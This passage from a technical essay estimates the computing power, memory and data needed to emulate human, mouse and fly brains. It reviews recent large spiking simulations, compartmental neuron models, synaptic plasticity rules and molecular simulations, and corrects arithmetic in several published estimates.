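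The method works less well when a fixed network is spread over more nodes, which running in real time would require. With four times as many nodes, the whole-brain network still ran at 94% of the ideal speed, but a half-sized network spread over eight times as many nodes ran at only 71%, because each node had too little computation left to fill the time spent waiting.

Fast links are also expensive. In *How Much Compute is Needed to Run a Human Brain Emulation?*, Andregg (2023) put the price of networking equipment at $10 per gigabit per second. At that price, the links for the 18,432 LineShine nodes in this run would cost about $295 million, half the price of a typical leading supercomputer.

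A chip that computes inside its own memory would fetch much less data. *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* (Chik, 2026) describes one from a team that hopes to model complex brain structures in real time. The 478-fold speed-up is a best case, and a faster chip does not by itself speed up the links to other chips.

### Recent large runs

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022; published in a journal in 2024 as Lu et al.), from a group at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes a spiking simulation with a human number of neurons. It used 14,012 GPUs to simulate 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. The simulation ran 65 times slower than a real brain when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 times slower when they fired 30 times a second. The running time less than doubled while the firing rate more than quadrupled,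 so much of that time must have gone to work that does not depend on spikes.

A shorter time step would have made the slowdown worse. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which describes a network of the same size, gives a time step of one millisecond, ten times longer than the step that Zanichelli and colleagues call typical. It also gives a memory speed of one terabyte per second for each GPU. If a synapse takes 8 bytes, as Sandberg and Bostrom assumed, the 14,012 GPUs together could fetch synapses about five times faster than the brain uses them when its neurons fire 7 times a second. The simulation ran more than 300 times slower than that rate would allow, although the calculation assumes perfectly orderly memory access, which no spiking network allows. Schons attributes the slowdown mainly to GPUs waiting for messages from one another.

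Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, faced a harder version of the memory problem because their program stores every synapse individually, which they say the Fudan simulator does not do. Their largest actual run had 230 million neurons and 2.59 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs. A smaller model of 32 visual areas of macaque cortex, with 4.1 million neurons, ran about 15 times slower than real time on 32 older GPUs.

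They also project that JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, could hold 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about the size of the human cortex. The group was preparing a run at that scale in early 2026. The projection builds on tests in which four processes each built their share of a much larger network, and the rest was never built. No spikes travel in such a test, so it can show that a network fits in memory but not how fast the network would run.

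| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Storage of synapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | Not stored individually |
| Golosio and colleagues, largest run | 230 million | 2.59 trillion | 1,024 GPUs | Stored individually |
| Golosio and colleagues, projection for JUPITER | 20 billion | 100 trillion | Most of the machine | Stored individually |
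| Feng and colleagues | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | Can be regenerated when needed |

The LineShine run has 100 trillion synapses, the most of any completed simulation here but the bottom of the range for a human brain. Its speed relative to a real brain is unknown because Feng and colleagues report a computation time of about 2,900 seconds but not how many seconds of brain activity it covered.

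### A human-sized network without a human's wiring

None of these networks emulates a human brain, even poorly, because none contains a human connectome. Schons notes that the Fudan team extrapolated its wiring from an MRI scan of one of the authors and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, five to ten times too few. The LineShine model also starts from MRI data and divides the cortex into 18,432 blocks of about 870,000 neurons each. The scan determines how likely one block is to connect to another, and random numbers determine which neurons connect.

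Random wiring also lets the LineShine program save so much memory. Instead of storing a neuron's synapses, the program can regenerate them from the same random seed whenever the neuron fires. In a test on part of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. But the method works only if the synapses never change and a random-number generator can reproduce them. An emulation of a scanned brain would have to store that brain's particular connections, and update them as it learned. It would therefore need considerably more memory than the LineShine run for the same number of synapses, even if its neurons were just as simple.

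The checks on these models are also far weaker than an emulation would need. The Fudan team placed a small test network inside the large one and compared its activity with that of the same network run on ordinary processors. The errors tended to grow over time, though the team judged them acceptable over the 0.8 seconds between brain-scan measurements. This tests whether the computer solved the equations correctly, but not whether the equations are right. Feng and colleagues compare firing patterns in "epilepsy" and "normal" versions of their model, using 5,638 of its 86 billion neurons. They acknowledge that simulated spikes and real brain scans do not yet match well.

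These runs do show that a computer can hold and update a network of this size, and roughly what that takes. For smaller animals, computing power stopped being the limit long ago. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple neurons, several times the 300 in the worm *C. elegans*. There is still no great model of the worm, which he attributes to a shortage of data for setting the neurons' parameters.

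### What point neurons have predicted in flies

The fruit fly offers a better test of point neurons because researchers have mapped its connectome, the wiring of its whole brain. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a leaky integrate-and-fire model built from that map. The model has about 100,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe, 2026). Each connection is either excitatory, raising the next neuron's voltage, or inhibitory, lowering it.

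The researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons and let the activity spread. Schons reports that the firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and that the model reproduced a single act of feeding and one of grooming, which the team then checked against real flies. This is the best evidence so far that a model with only wiring and very simple neurons can predict something specific about a brain.

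However, this evidence comes from a favourable case. Feeding and grooming are short, stereotyped responses to a clear stimulus, and wiring probably matters more to them than slow chemistry. Most of the virtual brain was silent during the feeding test so that it would not interfere, whereas a living fly's brain is always active. The model did not fly, court, sing or learn. Shiu also co-wrote the 2025 report that Schons's essay draws on, and holds equity in Eon Systems, a company working on fly emulation, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

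A body makes such a model more impressive to watch but not necessarily easier to judge. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* describes how software engineers got a model of a male fly's 166,000 neurons to run the video game Doom in 2026. Flies have no natural way to play Doom, so somebody had to choose which neurons would receive the game's signals and which would work the controls. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, those choices are part of the inputs I and the output rule G. If they are made cleverly, a network that works nothing like a fly's can still play competently.

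The same problem affects the "embodied Turing test" proposed by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues, which a virtual animal passes if its behaviour is indistinguishable from the real animal's. A model could pass with the wrong inner workings, which would make it a simulation rather than an emulation. Switching particular neurons on or off in both the model and the animal is a stricter test, because the model must then also reproduce the effects of those neurons on behaviour.

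Learning would be a hard test for any of these models. MindStudio's *What is brain emulation*, an article about Eon's work, points out that real flies avoid a stimulus for hours after it has been paired with punishment, and can remember it for days if the pairing is repeated. A virtual fly whose synapses never change could walk, groom and feed convincingly without ever learning to avoid the stimulus.

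## Neurons divided into compartments: what dendrites and ion channels add

Unlike a point neuron, a compartmental neuron has a shape, so the position of an input matters, and it fires because its ion channels open rather than by following a rule. Replacing point neurons with compartmental ones multiplies the computing needs by 10,000 in Sandberg and Bostrom's table, or by 100 once the arithmetic is corrected. More recent figures suggest that the increase could be as little as 2%. The estimates differ almost entirely because they assume different numbers of compartments per neuron.

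### Channels instead of a threshold

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley derived their equations from experiments on the giant axon of the squid. For a single compartment with voltage V, the main equation is:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h (V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴ (V − E_K) − g_L (V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacitance, which sets how much charge it takes to change the voltage, and I is the input current. The other three terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a constant leak. Each g is the conductance with every channel of that kind open, and each E is the voltage at which that current stops and reverses.

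The variables m, h and n lie between 0 and 1 and give the fraction of each kind of gate that is open. Each follows an equation of the same form:

dm/dt = α(V) (1 − m) − β(V) m

Closed gates open at the rate α and open gates close at the rate β, and both rates depend on the voltage. A sodium channel conducts only when three m gates and one h gate are all open, so the fraction of channels open is m³h. With m at 0.05 and h at 0.6, roughly the resting values in the squid, fewer than one sodium channel in 10,000 is open. If m jumps to 0.9 before h has time to change, 44% are open. The sodium that flows in raises the voltage further and opens more gates, and this runaway process is the spike. Then the h gates close, the potassium gates open and the voltage falls again, so a simulation of the gates doesn't need a programmed threshold or reset.

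Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the simulation takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond, compared with 4 to 40 for the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Much of the extra computation is for evaluating the exponential functions that give α and β.

### Joining the compartments

To give the neuron a shape, a modeller cuts its branches into short segments and lets current flow between neighbours. For segment j on an unbranched stretch:

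C dV_j/dt = I_j − (channel currents in j) + g (V_{j−1} − V_j) + g (V_{j+1} − V_j)

The last two terms are the coupling. Current flows in from a neighbour with a higher voltage and out to one with a lower voltage, in proportion to the difference. As the segments get shorter, the system approaches the cable equation, which engineers first used for undersea telegraph lines. For a dendrite with no channels except the leak, and V measured from rest, it is:

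λ² ∂²V/∂x² = τ ∂V/∂t + V

Here τ is the membrane's time constant and λ is its length constant. In a long, uniform dendrite, a steady voltage falls to 37% of its size over a distance λ. Since the model has only one voltage per compartment, each compartment has to be much shorter than λ.

Multiplying the number of compartments by the operations each one needs is a fair way to count operations, because simulators can use finer compartments without needing shorter time steps to remain stable. Halving a segment's length doubles the conductance to its neighbours and halves its capacitance, so voltage differences even out four times as fast. A program that updated each segment separately would then need time steps a quarter as long to remain stable. Simulators avoid the shorter steps by solving for all the new voltages in a neuron together. Cremonesi and Schürmann (2019), in *Telling neuronal apples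 from oranges*, note that for most neuron shapes this takes work proportional to the number of compartments.

### What a point neuron misses

In a detailed model of human pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, the voltage change from an input depends strongly on where in the cell it is measured. According to the Brain Simulation Platform's *Live Papers*, one input raises the voltage by about 12.7 millivolts in the head of the spine, the small knob on the dendrite where the synapse sits, but by only 0.3 millivolts at the cell body. The model needs about 134 synapses active at once to have an even chance of firing a spike there.

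About 20 synapses are enough to set off a local spike in the dendrite if they are all on the same branch. These spikes depend on NMDA receptors, which magnesium ions block until the voltage around them rises. Nearby inputs therefore help to unblock one another's receptors, while the same 20 inputs scattered over 20 branches would have little of this effect. A point neuron would respond the same way in both cases, because it receives the same total input. The model's dendrites could produce about 25 of these spikes independently and simultaneously, so the cell behaves a little like a two-layer network in which each branch has its own threshold.

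Dendrites can also detect when distant parts of the cell are active at about the same time. A spike at the cell body travels backwards into the dendrites as well as down the axon. If it reaches a distant branch just as input arrives there, the two together can trigger a long-lasting local response that neither would produce alone.

How many compartments this takes depends on which of these effects a modeller wants to capture. Zanichelli and colleagues, relying on Carlsmith's 2020 review, say that two to five are often enough for backward-travelling spikes and other interactions between the cell body and the dendrites. A teaching page from the Jones CompNeuro Lab, *2.3 Neurons*, describes a similar cortical model, with seven or nine compartments for each pyramidal neuron and one for each inhibitory neuron. But five compartments are far too few if brains rely heavily on computation in individual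 branches, because at most four of the five can represent dendrites, and the model therefore cannot include 25 branches that spike independently.

### Five compartments

Zanichelli and colleagues' more complex scenario nevertheless uses five compartments per neuron. Each compartment follows the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and each synapse follows the Tsodyks-Markram model, in which every spike uses up part of a store of neurotransmitter that then refills. A synapse that fires repeatedly can therefore weaken or strengthen for up to a few seconds.

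*Data Repository* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2026) contains the data files behind these estimates. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* quotes the cost inputs from those files, row by row. Its author says the AI model Claude mostly wrote the appendices, including the one with these figures, so the arithmetic is worth checking.

| Part of the model | FLOP/s for each | Number | Total FLOP/s | Share |
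|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with five compartments | 3.45 × 10^6 | 8.6 × 10^10 | 3.0 × 10^17 | 2% |
| Synapses | 8 × 10^4 | 1.7 × 10^14 | 1.36 × 10^19 | 98% |
| Whole brain | | | 1.39 × 10^19 | |

The multiplication is correct, and the sum matches the total that the essay quotes from the repository. The inputs also look reasonable. With a time step of 0.1 milliseconds, they allow 69 operations per compartment per step, or 690 per millisecond, a little over half of Izhikevich's 1,200. The eight operations per step for each synapse are on the low side for updating three state variables. The synapse figure matters much more than the neuron figure, since doubling it would almost double the total.

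The point-neuron scenario already needed about 10^19 FLOP/s. By this count, adding Hodgkin-Huxley channels and a few dendritic compartments to a model that already simulates the synapses barely increases the total computation.

Zanichelli and colleagues compare the scenario with the Colossus cluster, whose theoretical speed exceeds 10^20 FLOP/s. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* objects that this speed belongs to tensor cores, which only multiply dense blocks of numbers. A brain's connections are sparse and irregular, so a simulation has to use the chips' ordinary cores, which are much slower. At 16-bit precision, Colossus's 100,000 H100s would then supply about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, just short of what the scenario needs. At 32-bit precision, the scenario would need about 209,000 chips.

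### Ten thousand compartments

The inputs work out at 6.9 × 10^5 FLOP/s per compartment. Giving every neuron in the brain N compartments therefore costs about:

FLOP/s = 1.36 × 10^19 + N × 5.9 × 10^16

| Compartments per neuron | Neurons, FLOP/s | Whole brain, FLOP/s | Neurons' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^19 | under 1% |
| 5 | 3.0 × 10^17 | 1.4 × 10^19 | 2% |
| 100 | 5.9 × 10^18 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 30% |
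| 1,000 | 5.9 × 10^19 | 7.3 × 10^19 | 81% |
| 10,000 | 5.9 × 10^20 | 6.1 × 10^20 | 98% |

Going from one compartment per neuron to five raises the total computation by less than 2%. Going from five to 10,000, the number that Sandberg and Bostrom allowed, raises it 44-fold. Above about 230 compartments per neuron, the neurons require more computation than the synapses. With Izhikevich's 1,200 operations per millisecond in place of 690, the last row comes to 10^21, the same as the corrected electrophysiology row of the 2008 table. The difference between the 2008 and 2025 estimates therefore comes mostly from the number of compartments rather than the computation each one requires.

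In a program that skips silent synapses, neurons would account for most of the arithmetic with far fewer compartments. By the same essay's figures, five-compartment neurons would then account for about 95% of the arithmetic, and increasing the number to 10,000 compartments per neuron would multiply the total by nearly 2,000.

Memory grows more slowly than arithmetic as compartments are added. If each compartment stores four variables at four bytes each, 10,000 compartments per neuron add about 14 petabytes to the 2.7 petabytes needed for the synapses. This increases total memory sixfold, while the arithmetic increases 44-fold.

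For the electrical part of the model, 10,000 compartments is probably too many. The figure amounts to one compartment per synapse, and Sandberg and Bostrom did not derive it from the cable equation. In addition, in the human pyramidal model, an input that reaches 12.7 millivolts in the head of a spine still reaches 9.7 millivolts at the spine's base. Nearly all of the remaining loss happens along the dendrite, which a few hundred compartments could probably represent. Giving every spine its own compartment would mainly add the 3-millivolt drop across its neck. Separate compartments may matter more for chemistry, because a spine can hold molecules apart from the rest of the dendrite.

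The second reason is that most neurons are small. Some 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, and nearly all of those are granule cells, which typically have about four short dendrites. If each granule cell gets 10 compartments and every other neuron gets 10,000, the total falls from 6.1 × 10^20 to 1.3 × 10^20. A deep network trained to imitate a detailed neuron, for example, might make it unnecessary to simulate compartments at all.

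### The same calculation for a fly

In *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, including the computation inside each neuron seems to raise the estimate for a fruit fly over a million times, from 10^9 FLOP/s when the brain is treated purely as a network to 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

The first figure is about 135,000 neurons, times 1,000 synapses each, times 10 spikes a second. The result is in synaptic events per second, which equals FLOP/s only if each event takes one operation and the neurons themselves take none. The second figure is the first multiplied by 1.2 million, Izhikevich's estimate of the FLOP/s needed to simulate one Hodgkin-Huxley neuron.

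This calculation has a units error. The 1.2 million operations already cover everything the neuron does in a second, so they should be multiplied by the number of neurons. Multiplying them by synaptic events instead counts a full second of the neuron's activity every time one of its synapses receives a spike, which happens 10,000 times a second. The correct product for 135,000 neurons is 1.6 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and the synaptic events add little to it. The paper also gives 1.2 million as the operation count for a multicompartmental neuron, but it is the count for a single compartment.

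The published figure could still be about right by accident. Emulating the fly would take 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s if each neuron had about 7,400 compartments, which is not far from Sandberg and Bostrom's allowance for a human neuron but seems like a lot for a fly. With the 2025 inputs, a fly with 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses would need about 4.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s at five compartments per neuron and 10^15 at 10,000.

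That is a 200-fold difference, compared with 44-fold in the human brain. The fly has fewer synapses per neuron by this count, so its neurons start to need more computation than its synapses at about 40 compartments per neuron, instead of 230. The number of compartments therefore accounts for even more of the uncertainty in the fly, the animal researchers are most likely to emulate first, although a single modern GPU could in theory supply even the higher amount of computation.

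### When the synapse model matters more than the neuron's shape

Counting operations leaves out the time a processor spends waiting for data. Cremonesi and Schürmann modeled that waiting mathematically for three published networks. Two of them use point neurons. One of these has current-based synapses, in which each spike delivers a fixed amount of current. The other has conductance-based synapses, in which a spike opens channels and the resulting current depends on the receiving cell's voltage. The third network also has conductance-based synapses, but its neurons have detailed shapes.

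When a simulation uses more of a processor's cores, it eventually reaches a point where memory cannot deliver data any faster and further cores don't help. The two networks with conductance-based synapses reach that point early and in much the same way, with or without dendrites, although the researchers had expected the detailed network to behave differently from the other two. The network with current-based synapses can use more cores before reaching it. A program has to recompute conductance-based synapses at every time step, whereas most of the work for current-based ones happens only when a spike arrives.

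This does not make dendrites cheap. Cremonesi and Schürmann also predict how many neurons of each kind one 18-core processor could run in real time:

| Neuron | Synapse | Neurons in real time |
|---|---|---|
| Point | Current-based | 39,000 |
| Point | Conductance-based | 790 |
| Detailed shape | Conductance-based | about 4 |

Changing the synapse model multiplies the computation required by about 50, and adding the neuron's shape multiplies it by another 200. The first figure is rougher because the two networks compared also differ in their wiring, whereas the point neurons in the second comparison are simplified versions of the detailed ones. The factor of 200 is much larger than expected from the operation counts above for a few hundred compartments. Part of the reason may be that synapses on a point neuron can share one running total of their current, while a compartmental neuron needs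 a total for each compartment.

On a small cluster, the detailed network runs about 10,000 times slower than the one with current-based synapses. On a very large cluster, the difference can shrink to less than a factor of ten, because processors spend most of their time waiting for messages, whatever kind of neuron they are simulating. These predictions cover only one type of processor and leave out learning, but they make it hard to defend any single multiplier for adding dendrites.

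### A mouse cortex on Fugaku

The largest test of detailed neurons so far ran in 2025 on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Kuriyama, Akira and colleagues simulated a whole mouse cortex with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the summary of their paper in Neulite's *Publication*, a page by the developers of the simulation program. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who worked on the simulation and co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, told GeekWire (2025) that each neuron had hundreds of compartments. One second of activity took at most 32 seconds to compute, and Arkhipov said slowdowns by factors in the thousands are not uncommon for models this detailed.

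A 32-fold slowdown is impressive, but it is far worse than the operation count predicts. If each neuron had 500 compartments, the whole model would need about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s using the 2025 inputs. Fugaku is rated at 4.42 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so in theory it could have run the cortex about 80 times faster than real time, which is more than 2,000 times faster than it actually did.

Part of the explanation is probably that the work was hard to divide any further. Fugaku has 7.6 million cores, which leaves little more than one neuron for each. Using more cores would mean splitting single neurons between them, which is difficult because the voltages in a dendritic tree depend on one another. The developers have since written a version for GPUs. Their poster at the CNS 2026 conference describes a method for scheduling the calculations within each tree so that a GPU can do many of them at once.

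Arkhipov also said that Fugaku has the capacity to hold a model of a macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, though such a model might run much more slowly than the mouse model. This suggests that the mouse run left most of the machine's memory empty, so multiplying its hardware per neuron by 86 billion would greatly overstate the hardware needed for a human brain.

The simulated mouse cortex lacks plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input, as Arkhipov acknowledges. It probably also lacks dendritic spikes, the main reason for having so many compartments. Neulite's *Specifications and Limitations* lists support for only "perisomatic" neuron models. The Allen Institute's *Perisomatic single neurons* explains that these models take their shape from real cells but have active ion channels only at the cell body, so the dendrites can weaken and delay a signal on its way there but can't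 amplify it. NMDA receptors could still produce local spikes in such dendrites, but Neulite's only synapse model follows a fixed rise and decay after each incoming spike and omits the magnesium block that these local spikes depend on.

The Allen Institute has also fitted models with active channels in the dendrites to individual cells. Simulating a cortex with such models would take more arithmetic per compartment than the Fugaku simulation did, and researchers would first have to work out which channels belong on which branches.

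## Modelling synaptic molecules and gene expression

The estimates of about 10^19 FLOP/s for point neurons and for five-compartment neurons leave out long-term plasticity, the lasting strengthening and weakening of synapses. Modelling it with a simple rule adds about 0.1% to the computation. Simulating the molecules that do this job in a real synapse would take around 10^29 FLOP/s for the whole brain, about ten billion times as much as either estimate.

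### How a synapse grows stronger

The best-understood kind of lasting plasticity is long-term potentiation, in which strong activity makes an excitatory synapse stronger. It starts when glutamate, the neurotransmitter at most excitatory synapses, binds to NMDA receptors just as the voltage across the membrane rises. This rise, often caused by a spike travelling back into the dendrite, removes the magnesium ions blocking the receptors. Calcium then enters the spine through the open receptors within milliseconds, and its concentration is nearly back to normal about a tenth of a second later.

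Inside the spine, calcium binds to a small protein called calmodulin, which carries up to four calcium ions. Loaded calmodulin switches on an enzyme called CaMKII, which has 12 subunits arranged in two rings. When two neighbouring subunits both hold calmodulin, one can attach a phosphate group to the other, and the phosphate keeps that subunit active after the calcium has gone. A pair of fully loaded subunits takes about a second to do this. Another enzyme, PP1, removes the phosphates. A brief pulse of calcium thus keeps CaMKII active for minutes.

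Active CaMKII sets off reactions that add AMPA receptors to the synapse. These receptors carry most of the fast current at excitatory synapses, so the same amount of glutamate now changes the voltage more. The head of the spine also grows.

The early changes usually fade within hours unless the neuron makes new proteins. Signals from active synapses must first reach the nucleus, where the cell copies certain genes into messenger RNA. The cell then translates the RNA into protein, partly in the cell body and partly in the dendrites. According to a widely held theory, recently active synapses carry a temporary chemical tag that captures the new proteins.

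| Step | Typical timescale | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Calcium entry | Milliseconds to a tenth of a second | Each spine |
| CaMKII activation | Seconds to start, minutes to fade | Each spine |
| Receptor insertion and spine growth | Minutes | Each spine |
| Gene expression | Tens of minutes to hours | The nucleus, for the whole cell |
| Protein synthesis and lasting growth | Hours to days | Cell body and dendrites, supplying many synapses |

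An emulation probably can't skip the later steps by letting CaMKII store the memory. Some neuroscientists once proposed that CaMKII and PP1 form a switch that stays on permanently, even as the cell replaces its molecules. Bartol, Ordyan and colleagues (2025), in *A spatial model of autophosphorylation of CaMKII*, found no such switch in their simulation of a spine. They add that an earlier model could produce one only with protein concentrations unlike those in real spines.

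### What fixed synapses leave out

A program can store information only in its state variables. In the five-compartment scenario, none of these variables holds a change for more than a few seconds, so the model could keep information longer only if its neurons kept one another firing. People may keep a phone number in mind partly in this way, but they lose the number once something else takes over the activity.

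An emulation with fixed synapses would be able to learn less than a person with anterograde amnesia. People with that condition can often still learn new physical skills, even if they do not remember practising them. The emulation could not learn these skills, because they also depend on lasting changes in synapses.

### Simple rules for learning

The most common rule for long-term plasticity, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, uses only the times of spikes. Let Δt be the time from a spike in the sending neuron to a spike in the receiving one. The synapse's strength w then changes by:

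Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if the sender fires first (Δt > 0)

Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) if the receiver fires first (Δt < 0)

A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible change, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect shrinks as the time between the spikes grows. With A₊ and A₋ at 1% and both time constants at 20 milliseconds, a synapse gains 0.6% if its input arrives 10 milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires, and loses 0.6% if it arrives 10 milliseconds after.

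The program applies this rule only when there is a spike. If each synapse receives one spike a second and each update takes 100 operations, updating 1.7 × 10^14 synapses takes 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, the 0.1% mentioned above.

The rule is cheap partly because it leaves so much out. As Zanichelli and colleagues note, its basic form cannot reproduce the way that plasticity depends on how fast neurons fire or on whether their spikes come in bursts. Some modellers add terms for groups of three or more spikes. Others simulate the calcium in each spine and let it drive the change:

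dw/dt = η(c) [Ω(c) − w]

Here c is the calcium concentration, Ω(c) is the strength towards which the synapse moves, and η(c) is how fast it moves. Moderate calcium makes Ω low, so the synapse weakens, while high calcium strengthens the synapse. At resting calcium levels, η is close to zero, so the synapse keeps its strength.

Calcium levels change continuously, so this rule needs regular updates. If each update takes eight operations, as in the synapse model from the five-compartment scenario, updating every 0.1 milliseconds doubles the total to about 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Updating every 10 milliseconds adds only 1%, but that is coarse for a calcium pulse that lasts about 100 milliseconds.

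Molecular simulations provide some evidence that the timing rule is a by-product of calcium dynamics. *Calmodulin Activation by Calcium Transients in the Postsynaptic Density* (Keller, Franks and colleagues, 2008) simulated calcium in the dense layer of proteins beneath a synapse. Much more calmodulin became active when glutamate arrived 10 milliseconds before a spike than when the spike came first. *Dendritic spine morphology regulates calcium* links the two kinds of model directly by using stochastic simulations of calcium in spines of different shapes to predict how much the synapse's strength changes.

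### Simulating every molecule

*MCell4 with BioNetGen* (Husar, Ordyan and colleagues, 2024) describes MCell4, a program that tracks each molecule individually. At each time step, every free molecule moves a short distance in a random direction. If it hits a molecule it can react with, the program draws a random number to decide whether the two react.

Bartol and colleagues used MCell4 to simulate CaMKII in a spine whose shape came from electron microscope images of a hippocampus. The spine has a volume of 0.016 cubic micrometres and contains 15 NMDA receptors, 60 CaMKII assemblies, 290 calmodulin molecules and only 12 molecules of PP1. At the resting concentration of calcium, a spine of this size contains about one free calcium ion on average. Equations for concentrations describe such small numbers poorly because they treat the amount of each molecule as a continuous quantity.

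Another drawback of using concentrations is that a model needs a separate one for each state of a molecule. Each of the 12 subunits of CaMKII can be in any of 18 states in the version that Husar and colleagues tested, so a whole assembly has about 10^14 distinct states. Describing 60 molecules this way would take about 10^14 variables, so it is much easier to follow each molecule individually. The 2008 table allows ten states per protein at level 8, so its estimate for that level would be far too low if the model had to list every state of CaMKII.

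The spine simulation also has a measured computing time to compare with the table. Bartol and colleagues ran 50 simulations for each condition on 50 computers, and each set took 7 to 10 days to cover 11 seconds of simulated time. The 2026 LessWrong essay that quotes the figures used to estimate computation for five-compartment neurons converts this to about 2,400 core-hours (hours of work by one processor core) for ten seconds.

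That figure is about ten times too high. According to Husar and colleagues, MCell4 uses a single thread, so a run keeps only one core busy, and 7 to 10 days of one core is 170 to 240 core-hours. The essay seems to have assumed ten cores per run. The corrected calculation for a whole brain is:

170 to 240 core-hours ÷ 11 seconds = 56,000 to 79,000 core-seconds per simulated second

× 10^10 FLOP/s per core = 6 to 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s per synapse

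× 1.7 × 10^14 synapses = about 10^29 FLOP/s

With the essay's 2,400 core-hours, the answer would be about 10^30.

The least certain number in this calculation is the assumed round figure of 10^10 FLOP/s per core. MCell4 spends much of its time generating random numbers and checking for collisions, so the true count of floating-point operations may be much lower. Regardless of that figure, running every synapse in real time would take about 10^19 cores, more than a trillion times as many as the Fugaku supercomputer has.

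The model also covers only one chain of reactions and stops before any receptors move. The essay's guess is that a reasonably complete model of plasticity would need 10 to 100 times more computation, raising the total to between 10^30 and 10^31. On the other hand, the simulation includes a short piece of dendrite with some 10,300 calmodulin molecules, about 35 times as many as the spine. Neighbouring spines in a real neuron would share that dendrite, so multiplying the whole simulation by the number of synapses counts the shared dendrite repeatedly.

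Even 10^31 is a trillion times less than the 10^43 that Sandberg and Bostrom give for level 10, which models individual molecules. Two of their assumptions account for the gap. They use 10^15 time steps a second, while Husar and colleagues tested a similar CaMKII model with a million steps a second. They also count 10^25 molecules, or about 60 billion for every synapse. The spine simulation tracks only the kinds of molecule that take part in its reactions, probably tens of thousands of molecules in all. A model can therefore track individual molecules while leaving out most of those in the brain.

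### Why gene expression can be cheap

Gene expression follows synaptic chemistry in the chain of events, but it is slow and happens once per cell rather than once per synapse. The 2008 table places it at a higher level of detail than synaptic chemistry and lists more computation for it, based on a model that updates every protein in every compartment 10,000 times a second. The rows below keep the table's 1,000 operations per update and change only what the model updates and how often.

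| What the model updates | Entities | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proteins and small molecules, as in 2008 | 10^19 | 10,000 | 10^26 |
| All of them, slowly | 10^19 | 1 | 10^22 |
| 100 small molecules per compartment quickly, the other 900 slowly | 10^19 | 10,000 or 1 | 10^25 |
| 20,000 genes in each neuron | 1.7 × 10^15 | 1 per minute | 3 × 10^16 |

Updating everything once a second would cut the estimate by four orders of magnitude, but it isn't realistic because some of the small molecules, such as calcium, change within milliseconds. If all 100 kinds of small molecule keep the fast rate, updating the proteins less often cuts the estimate by only a factor of ten.

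Some proteins also act too fast to simulate in one-second steps. In Bartol and colleagues' model, a molecule of PP1 can remove up to 11.5 phosphates a second. Updating all the proteins 100 times a second would take about 10^24 FLOP/s. A sensible program would instead give each reaction its own time step, and the total FLOP/s would depend mostly on how many fast reactions it had to include.

Modelling the genes themselves takes very little computation. Updating 20,000 genes in each of 86 billion neurons once a minute takes 3 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 0.2% of the computation for the five-compartment brain. Adding a similar number of non-neuronal cells would double that.

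Memory is a bigger problem. Storing four bytes for each gene's messenger RNA and four for its protein in every neuron would take about 14 petabytes, five times as much as the synapses need in the five-compartment scenario. But the program would read each number only once a minute, so it could keep them in slower, cheaper storage.

These figures hold only if researchers know which equations to run. The most complete models of a living cell are of JCVI-syn3A, a bacterium whose genome researchers cut down to fewer than 500 genes. These models also use separate methods for fast processes, such as metabolism, and slow ones, such as gene expression. A human neuron has about forty times as many genes, along with a nucleus, dendrites and thousands of synapses that influence which genes it expresses. Lack of knowledge is a much bigger obstacle to modelling gene expression than lack of computing power.

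### Using the detail once

An emulation might not need to simulate molecules. Researchers could simulate one synapse in full detail under many conditions, fit a simple rule to the results, and run only the rule in the emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest a similar role for molecular dynamics, which simulates individual atoms. These simulations usually cover only billionths of a second or less, so they could never emulate a brain, but they could supply parameters for simpler models of ion channels.

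Working out a rule from detailed simulations of one synapse would take far less computation than simulating the whole brain in the same detail. A million simulations of one synapse, each covering an hour, add up to 3.6 billion seconds of synaptic activity. The 1.7 × 10^14 synapses in a human brain produce that much activity in about 21 microseconds, so the million simulations would take no more computation than running the whole brain at the same level of detail for that long.

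At the speed of Bartol and colleagues' runs, simulating one hour of synaptic activity would take six to nine years. More processors would not shorten this, because each run uses a single thread. Brute-force simulation could therefore cover the first seconds or minutes of a synaptic change, but not the hours in which gene expression matters.

Treating some molecules as concentrations would speed up the simulation. Husar and colleagues did this for one protein in a model of a circadian clock, the chemical cycle by which cells keep daily time, and the program ran four times faster. However, when molecules moved slowly, the clock ran at a different rate than in the full simulation, because slow molecules gather near the genes that produce them and a single average concentration doesn't capture this.

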